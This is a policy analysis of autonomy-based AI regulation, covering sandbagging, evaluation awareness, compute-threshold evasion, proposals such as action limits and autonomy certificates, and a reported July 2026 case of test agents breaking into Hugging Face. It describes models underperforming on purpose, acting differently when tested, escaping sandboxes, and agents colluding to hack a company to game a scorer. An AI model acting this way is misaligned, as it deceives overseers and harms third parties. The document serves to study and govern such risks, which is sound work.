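If a high score on an autonomy test brings legal duties, a developer has a reason to want a low one. It can test its model half-heartedly, or train the model to fail particular tests. A model may also act differently because it recognises a test, whether or not its developer intended it to. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a developer or a model deliberately keeps the model's performance below its true ability.

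### Testing with too little effort

The UK's AISI has measured how much a model's score depends on the testers' effort. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit many answers to each task. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are points on its own scale. The gains from more tokens and from more answers overlap, so they cannot be added together.

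| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
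| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

A 12-point gain could decide whether a duty applies. If the law set the threshold at 50%, a model that scored 55% with a generous budget might score 43% with an ordinary one and avoid the duty.

A larger token budget barely raised scores on the two software benchmarks, which most resemble autonomy tests, partly because testers already use large budgets there. Published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro range from about 473,000 tokens to 16 million, so a developer who wanted a low score could choose a budget near the bottom of that range and still cite precedent. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used only simple techniques, so a skilled team could probably raise scores further.

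Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. If a law fixed the test budget, test results would therefore tend to understate the abilities of each generation of models by more than the last.

Extra computation doesn't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores generally rose with spending, but that the most expensive runs did not always do best on a test of defensive security. *CT0* (2026) says that a Cybench score with no stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Because the effect of budget varies by model and test, a regulator can't correct a low-budget score with a standard formula and needs to see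 results at several budgets.

A developer could also submit an early version of a model for testing and release a stronger one. METR recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before the model's release. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the timing to lower the result, and outsiders who test before release can only test the versions available at the time. A law would still have to specify how much a model may change before someone must test it again.

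None of these choices requires a false statement, and each has an innocent explanation, since large budgets are expensive and testers make mistakes. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its autonomy tests had lacked basic elicitation.

### Volkswagen and models trained to fail

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product tuned to its test. For several years, the company sold cars with software that detected a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from moving cars. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted to the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

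*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) compares these "defeat devices" with an experiment by van der Weij and co-authors, who fine-tuned language models so that a password changed their scores on a benchmark. A developer could in principle keep such a password secret and give testers a model that seemed unable to copy itself. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that models in the same work did badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their general performance, so a regulator could not rely on a drop in other scores to reveal the manipulation.

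There appears to be no public case of a major AI developer doing this to a safety test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint experiment by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, examines how well testers would detect it. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but performed honestly. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

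The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

The training worked much better than the detection. After training on a single correct demonstration of the test task, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some honest models also improved, so the team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging.

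That ambiguity matters less for an autonomy trigger, because the trigger depends on what a model can do. A model that passes after one demonstration has the ability for most practical purposes, regardless of why it failed before. A regulator could apply the duty based on the score after training without accusing anyone of deception. It would need proof of intent only to punish the developer for deception.

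Training on demonstrations of other tasks did not work, so this remedy requires a correct example of the task being tested. For self-replication, such an example may be hard to produce and dangerous to keep. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to. Their study used tests with clear right answers, one underlying model for the sandbaggers and one team of investigators, so it does not provide a reliable detection rate.

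Models might also sandbag without such training. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there is no evidence yet that they do it spontaneously. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) states that leading models have strategically underperformed on capability tests. These findings are compatible if the models Apollo describes underperformed in scenarios that gave them a reason to.

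A legal threshold could give models a reason to underperform on tests. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models underperformed after a prompt led them to believe that high capability would result in shutdown or the removal of knowledge. If a law restricted every model above a certain score, that belief would be partly true, and the law would probably appear in future models' training data. Most autonomy tests have structured, checkable outputs, such as code, and the same paper suggests that such tests may be more reliable than multiple-choice tests.

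### When a model recognises a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it deceives its user. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic had also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

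A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a narrower measure, for which Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the audits, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

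Other researchers have measured how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one environment, chosen because it was likely to show a difference. For an earlier model, Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported "only modest behavioral effects".

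All these results concern conduct, whereas an autonomy trigger depends mainly on ability. Suppose an agent finds an unguarded password during a test, suspects a trap and leaves it alone. A conduct test would record good behaviour that might not recur in real use. In an ability test, the testers would tell the agent to use the password and see whether it could get into the next machine. An agent that tries to follow its instructions has no reason to do worse when it knows it is being tested. Test recognition therefore weakens claims that a model behaves well much more than claims about what it can do.

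Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it also refused 64% of the time in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would lower its score to about 16% (0.36 × 45%), and it would look hardly more capable than the earlier models. An ability test should therefore leave refusals out, as AISI did, or use a version of the model trained not to refuse.

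The remaining danger is that a model recognises an ability test and hides what it can do, which is known as sandbagging. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, and that source is becoming less dependable. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

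So far, much of the misconduct in ability tests has pushed scores up. In one case that AISI describes, a faulty set-up had made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. Reviewers who look only for suspiciously low scores would miss this kind of misconduct.

### Ways to check a low score

Outside testers can do more with greater than ordinary access to a model. Apollo Research recommends giving them the model's unedited reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning would let them use the training remedy that worked in the sandbagging experiment. Apollo Research is an outside tester and would benefit from such a rule, but the experiment supports its argument.

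Current arrangements provide much less. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its visible reasoning. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on the earlier Mythos 5 and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. The tasks were too easy, so more honest testing would not have solved that problem.

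According to Apollo Research, the EU's Code of Practice already requires elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the assessment. A statute could be more specific and require developers to test with at least the best scaffold and largest budget that they offer to customers, and to publish scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. It could then penalise a developer if independent testers got a much higher score at the time using ordinary methods. Later tests would not count, because they may use a better scaffold that did not exist when the developer ran its own.

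Evidence from real use exposed Volkswagen, and AI developers have similar evidence in their logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, made after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Software flagged 9.2 million for review by a Claude model, which found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Most of these records came from testing and training, but a developer could search customers' use in the same way, subject to privacy rules. If the logs showed an agent regularly finishing week-long projects for customers, they would contradict a test result of two hours. However, the developer owns the logs, whereas outsiders could test Volkswagen's cars on public roads. If people download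 a model and run it themselves, its developer may have no logs at all.

Developers also have a commercial reason to advertise high ability. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic tells customers that the models completed otherwise infeasible software migrations and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A company that made such claims would find it awkward to then report a low time horizon to a regulator. This pressure is strongest for results on long tasks, which customers pay for. It has little effect on results for self-replication, which no company advertises, or for models that a developer uses only internally.

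### Evading a compute threshold instead

A developer can stay under a compute threshold without misreporting its training compute. Ansari lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. Distillation also works where the law doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. With any of these techniques, a model can be more capable than one would expect from its reported compute.

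Developers can also lawfully avoid a compute threshold by training just below it, which sacrifices little capability if the planned run was near the threshold and much more if it was far above. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 operations gives up a tenth of the compute and probably very little capability. Cutting a run of 10^27 operations to the same level gives up about 90% of the compute. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, that cut would leave the developer about two years behind where it could have been.

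Splitting a training run among several cloud companies, by contrast, does not change the total number of operations, so the duty still applies and the developer would have to hide the run to avoid it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods make splitting more practical because the separate parts need to exchange data less often. One model trained over the internet exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies could look for split runs, but they would have to share information with each other.

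Hiding a very large training run still takes a lot of equipment, electricity and people who might reveal it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer training a model like Llama 3.1 405B on clusters of no more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips each, joined by home-quality internet connections. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed and the connections caused no delays, the training would occupy about 180 such clusters for a year.

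Compute is thus easier to trace through records than ability is. Cloud companies already keep billing records of the chips each customer uses, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training from such operating data with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested that software against customers who disguise their work, and the records don't cover a company's own data centres. But an auditor with access to the company's accounts would at least know which figures to add up to calculate its compute.

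Capability tests are easier to game than compute measurements because a developer can lower a score without weakening the product. Compute is also easier to audit, provided the law says what to count. But outsiders with access to the model can repeat a capability test, and one well-documented success is enough to overturn a developer's low score. Repeated failures by honest, well-equipped testers make the low score more believable but don't prove it.

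## Academic proposals to regulate by degree of autonomy

Because low test scores are hard to trust, some researchers want rules that depend less on testing each model. They would prohibit building certain agents, cap the number of actions an agent may take without human involvement, or certify how closely users must supervise it. Others would keep capability tests but consider other properties alongside autonomy.

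### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, April 2024) makes the strictest proposal, which is to stop developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to favor whichever plan is estimated to serve a goal best over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. People control the reward and may withhold it, so an agent that planned far better than people would have a strong incentive to take control of the reward.

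Testers would want to know whether such an agent would escape human control if it could. Giving it a real opportunity is dangerous because it might succeed, and a fake one is informative only if the agent doesn't recognise it. In a September 2024 interview with the podcast host Jakub Kraus, the lead author, Michael Cohen, said researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that such tricks work, and none would apply to an agent that could see through them. This worry is more concrete now that the UK AI Security Institute has found that a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test.

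Cohen and colleagues would therefore identify the banned agents by the resources needed to build them. Regulators would list the capabilities that could let an agent escape control, estimate the computing power and kind of training needed to produce them, and forbid development above that level. They could relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

This is the strongest argument against an autonomy trigger that applies only after a model is measured, because by the time testers have a model to measure, the test may be dangerous or its result misleading. The problem, like test recognition in general, undermines tests of conduct more than tests of ability. But a sufficiently capable agent might hide its abilities too, so lawmakers would have to set the trigger well below the level at which that becomes likely. The ban also depends on measurement, since regulators can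 hardly estimate the resources needed to produce a dangerous capability without testing weaker models first.

Cohen told Kraus that training compute was a crude way to set the threshold and did not settle on a figure, mentioning exponents in both the twenties and the thirties. Cohen also conceded that the ban would catch some harmless systems. For example, it might stop a company from training a large agent to plan a reservoir's water releases over several decades.

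Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, arguing that they would not use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as hybrids whose strength came from imitating human text, with weak reinforcement learning added. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the exemption would probably cover few of today's leading models. Cohen has also worked on a design that confines an agent to a sealed room and rewards it only for what happens there before the door opens. Such an agent would have no reason to plan for the outside world, but Cohen accepted that the design would be inconvenient for many businesses.

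According to Cohen, many academics dismiss the danger as speculation or say other risks concern them more, without identifying a mistake in the argument. But its premises are open to dispute. In earlier work on reinforcement learning, Cohen assumes, among other things, that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it considers tampering with its reward a possible way to succeed, and that a takeover is feasible. Cohen accepts that these assumptions don't hold for every possible agent.

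### Autonomy combined with generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes banning only systems that use extreme amounts of compute and placing graduated duties on those below that level. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale AI risk, argues that the gravest dangers come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by this combination.

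Its appendix defines each property and gives examples:

- A system has strong autonomy if it performs, "or can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
- Strong generality means a wide range of uses, including tasks the system was not specifically trained for. GPT-4 qualifies, while AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, does not.
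- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties determines the risk tier:

| Tier | Trigger | Duty for training | Duty for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case approved by national authorities |
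| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case keeping the risk of major harm below authorised levels, plus independent safety audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the national authority's approval for a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk; also requirements including cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
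| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Same |

The phrase "can easily be made to perform" would stop a developer from avoiding the autonomy criterion by selling a model without a scaffold. Aguirre also counts a larger model's training compute toward the total for any model distilled from it, which the usual compute count leaves out. By the essay's rough conversion, the inference cap equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

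The tiers are hard to apply before training, when nobody can measure the finished model's properties. To know whether to register the model or seek approval, a developer would have to predict whether it would be strong in two or three of those properties. The definitions also don't specify what counts as "significant" oversight or "expert-level" performance. A leading agent in late 2026 can take on tasks that would occupy a person for a week, so it could plausibly fall into RT-3, but its developer could reply that models still fail to meet employers' standards on much real work.

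Aguirre would also impose strict liability for harm caused by systems strong in all three properties. A person harmed by such a system would not have to prove that its developer had been careless, and could claim against any of the companies responsible. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. The developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. A passive system has very little ability to act without direct human control, even after modest changes. An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's evidence that a system was passive, but a low score on an autonomy test would still help the developer's case.

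A developer could also avoid strict liability by keeping compute at least ten times below the caps (no more than 10^26 FLOP for training). The hypothetical model described earlier was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and completes half of a set of day-long software tasks. If it were strong in all three properties, it would be in RT-3 and need a safety case, but its low compute could exempt it from strict liability. Aguirre intends compute to be a simple safe harbour, but here it would exempt the kind of small, capable system that an autonomy trigger is supposed to cover.

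In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre acknowledges that compute caps will become harder to maintain. Better chips would let smaller clusters reach the capped amount, and better algorithms might require lower caps or make compute largely irrelevant. A more detailed system based on capability or risk might then have to replace the caps. Aguirre sees liability as a faster first step because the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

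### A limit on consecutive actions

A regulator could instead limit how long an agent works alone, whatever its measured ability. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes capping the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human intervenes. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would keep training compute as one part of regulation but argues that it fails to identify agents whose abilities come from reasoning at inference.

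Osogami argues that counting inference compute would not solve this. The effect of extra inference varies by method and task, and several people may run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. Agents can also store the results of one run for use in another. An agent that keeps learning can replace a long search with a single quick step, and then needs little inference to do the same task.

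The proposal regulates an agent's actions because they can be logged, whereas nobody can observe the full state of an open-ended environment such as the internet. Designers would first exclude actions that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A short sequence of individually safe actions should carry little risk, but Osogami is concerned that thousands or millions of them could together produce a catastrophe.

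The basic rule allows sequences of length T once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length T − 1 carry very low risk. Osogami justifies it with an unknown function g, which gives each sequence a danger score. A sequence is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose that one extra action can raise the score by at most 1, and that every sequence of length T − 1 scores −1 or lower. Then:

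g(sequence of length T) ≤ −1 + 1 = 0

Osogami compares this to accepting models trained with 10^25 FLOP because those trained with 10^24 have proved very safe. Both approaches depend on the assumption that a small step beyond what people have already tried will not sharply increase the danger.

A developer or deployer would have to submit three things to a regulator:

- the action space, which is a description of everything the agent may do by itself
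- the autonomy limit, which is the longest sequence it may perform before a human intervenes, with an explanation of how to count it
- the safety evidence, which is test results and operating records showing that shorter sequences are safe

The regulator would then decide whether to permit deployment. Limits could differ between agents, so one that controls physical equipment might be allowed fewer steps than one that only writes text.

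Osogami would count the actions of agents that work together in an "action graph", which links each action to the ones it depends on. A graph of N actions would be acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions had proved very safe. Without this rule, a company could divide a 1,000-step job among ten agents with 100 steps each. A central controller could keep the total, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate without anyone arranging it.

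### Testing the limit on a 100-step agent

Suppose a regulator limits a coding agent to 100 steps. The agent's first command starts a program that sends 10,000 requests to a cloud company. The agent has used one step if the regulator counts commands, but if the regulator counts outside requests, the agent should have stopped after the first 100.

Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as requests to outside services, and ignoring reasoning tokens. This count works better for the 100-step agent, but the monitoring software would have to record what any program the agent starts does, as well as what the agent types. If the program ran on another company's server, the agent's log might contain only the command that started it.

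The requirement to list permitted actions is hard to apply to agents that use a command line. A command line can run almost any program, so "run a command" is too broad for a designer to judge safe in advance. Osogami accepts that an agent is not ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended to make individual actions safe. Read strictly, this would exclude many coding agents before the regulator considered how many steps to allow.

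Developers would propose both the list and the counting method. Osogami argues that this encourages definitions that let the agent do useful work, but it also rewards developers for counting in large units. The regulator would have to check that a "step" meant roughly the same thing in each company's filing.

A law would also have to say what resets the count of steps. If a single click lets the agent continue, it could take 10,000 steps with 99 approvals from someone who reads none of the requests. The agent might also save its notes at step 100 for a new copy to pick up. Counting both runs as part of the same action graph would close that loophole, if the regulator could tell they were connected.

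In Osogami's formula, sequences of length T are acceptable but may have no safety margin left, so the regulator needs new evidence before allowing T + 1, even if the move from T − 1 to T was safe. If it required a week of trouble-free use at each length, raising the limit from 100 steps to 1,000 would take 900 weeks, or more than 17 years. Raising it by 10% at a time would take only 25 rounds, but in each round the regulator would have to assume that ten or more extra actions were as harmless as one.

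Mistakes would also accumulate. If the regulator had a 0.1% chance of wrongly judging each new length safe, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 900 rounds would be about 59% (1 − 0.999^900). A clean record also can't rule out rare disasters. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, or around 1,000 failures in a million runs.

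A sudden jump in danger would defeat the rule. Suppose an agent needs 150 actions to install a working copy of itself elsewhere. Every sequence of 149 actions would look harmless, and the next action would complete the copy. Osogami excludes this case by assuming that a very safe sequence always leaves the world in a very safe state, which would be false if a copy were almost finished. But checking that assumption requires information about the state of the world, and the rule counts actions because that information is hard to get.

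The limit still has an advantage over a capability test, because a developer can't avoid it by making the model do badly in an evaluation. An inspector can check the agent's logs during ordinary use. Osogami would have the agent count its own actions and shut down at the limit. A counter that the agent cannot alter would be safer, because agents have got around other restrictions. Osogami intends the proposal to slow the growth of autonomy and presents it as a baseline for further research.

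### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability and from "agency", which depends partly on the agent's tools. A calculator agent that runs all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for advice has high agency but little autonomy.

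Their five levels are named after the user's role. They illustrate each with the same agent and the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy:

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises sources while the user plans and directs the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user can edit, shares the tasks and lets the user take over any of them |
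| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks the user about priorities and sources |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone unless it needs something such as a password or permission for an important action |
| L5 | Observer | Completes the report alone; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at L2. They warn that users of L4 agents may approve actions without thinking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this. They say the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though L5 might be justified in a closed environment or where human intervention would make the result worse.

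Other researchers have adopted the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to classify the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts it and adds a separate scale for the reach of an agent's actions. It points out that human approval doesn't make an action reversible. For example, if a person approves the deletion of a database that has no backup, the data are still lost.

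### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that a government agency, non-profit or company issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate.

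The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and operating environment. Giving the agent access to a database, for example, would require renewal, though a certifier could review small changes quickly. A developer that changed its agent every week might need to renew the certificate each time.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring the level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person or another AI system helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to succeed.

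This test doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. Suppose a company designs an agent to run without supervision, but it completes only 40% of the tasks when the required rate is 80%. It fails the first round, and the later rounds may not help because it has no way to accept assistance. The agent could then receive no level, even though it operates with the autonomy of L5 and its unreliability makes that autonomy more dangerous. A certifier would also need to examine the agent's actual permissions.

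Testing with assistance is still useful for capability thresholds. Feng and colleagues criticise company frameworks that ask only whether a model can complete a task alone. An agent that earns money on its own may be barely more dangerous than one that needs a user to click "approve" once, yet only the first would pass such a test.

### Autonomy and liability

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, uses autonomy to decide who should pay for harm. Borrowing from UK vehicle law, it would leave most liability with users at lower levels of autonomy and shift more to developers as users lose control. Strict liability might be appropriate for Level 5 agents, which have open-ended access and little human oversight. Developers would then have a financial reason to add spending approvals and other controls that keep an agent at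 a lower level.

Interface recognises that a user who expected the developer to pay might deploy a very autonomous agent without checking whether it was suitable. Interface would therefore leave some responsibility with the user even at level 5. It also acknowledges that AI agents have no equivalent of the official authorisation required for self-driving vehicles, and that researchers don't yet have a realistic way to measure the levels.

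### Autonomy and access to models

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, use autonomy to decide who may obtain a system. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone could download them. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, with registration and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use.

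An independent body would rate each system for capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The highest rating would determine the tier. Training compute could set a minimum tier, but a low figure would not cancel a high autonomy rating. The autonomy scale has five levels:

- 0: The system only responds to prompts.
- 1: It uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation.
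- 2: It carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- 3: It works for extended periods with delegated authority over external actions.
- 4: It can acquire resources, start sub-agents or change its own deployment.

Levels 3 and 4 "push a system toward Tier 3" even if its capability alone would place it in Tier 2. Toh and Jain don't say whether these levels always put a system in Tier 3, but they place any system offered for autonomous operation there. A modest agent sold to sort a company's files overnight could therefore face the same access restrictions as a leading model. Level 4 is also very broad, covering both starting a sub-agent to search some files and acquiring servers, which is much more alarming.

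Downloadable models are hard to assign to an autonomy level because anyone can add a scaffold. A model released as a level 0 chatbot could become part of a level 3 agent the same day, so a regulator would have to rate the most autonomous system that someone could easily build from it. Toh and Jain point out that safety training can also be undone after release, as when one team removed it from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They also concede that some developers will publish models regardless, and that restricting access would concentrate power in fewer hands.

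### One agent on seven scales

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent works overnight on a company's software. It edits files, runs tests and starts sub-agents without asking, but needs an engineer's approval before it changes the live product. The engineers set its limits in advance and don't watch it work.

Two other frameworks have levels for such an agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the autonomy an organisation allows from A1 to A5, with control moving from live supervision to rules set beforehand and then to delegated authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has levels from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it acts and delegates to other agents. The table applies each proposal's definitions to the example.

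| Proposal | Likely result | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4 of L1–L5 | The user only approves important actions |
| Interface | Level 4 of 1–5 | It has broad freedom, with sign-off for some actions |
| Toh and Jain | Level 4 of 0–4 | It can start sub-agents |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | A4 of A1–A5 | People control it through rules set in advance |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | A4 of A0–A4 for delegated work; A2 for changes to the live product | It delegates some work but needs approval for other actions |
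| Aguirre | Strong autonomy | It performs many-step tasks without significant oversight |
| Osogami | Depends on the permitted limit | The number of actions between human interventions |

Several scales rate the agent at level 4, which is the highest level on two of them and the second highest on three. A law requiring an audit at "autonomy level 4" would need to name the scale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* explicitly does not present its levels as universal.

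Changes to the agent would also affect the ratings differently. If the company disabled sub-agents, the agent would drop to level 3 on Toh and Jain's scale but stay at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the engineer's role would not change. If the company required approval for every command, Feng and colleagues would lower the agent's level, and Osogami's count would restart after each approval. Aguirre would probably still call its autonomy strong, since the company could easily remove the approvals.

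## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to do it. The incident offers a way to check whether each proposed trigger would have applied in time.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

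*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

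OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

The agents appear to have been trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but thought an automated scorer would reject it because they had obtained it by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the attack could not have improved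 their results.

Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which they analysed largely with AI agents. They could not query the research model, and OpenAI could redact their report. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. It also excluded events before 26 June, so the evidence on earlier warning signs comes from OpenAI itself.

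### Which triggers would have applied

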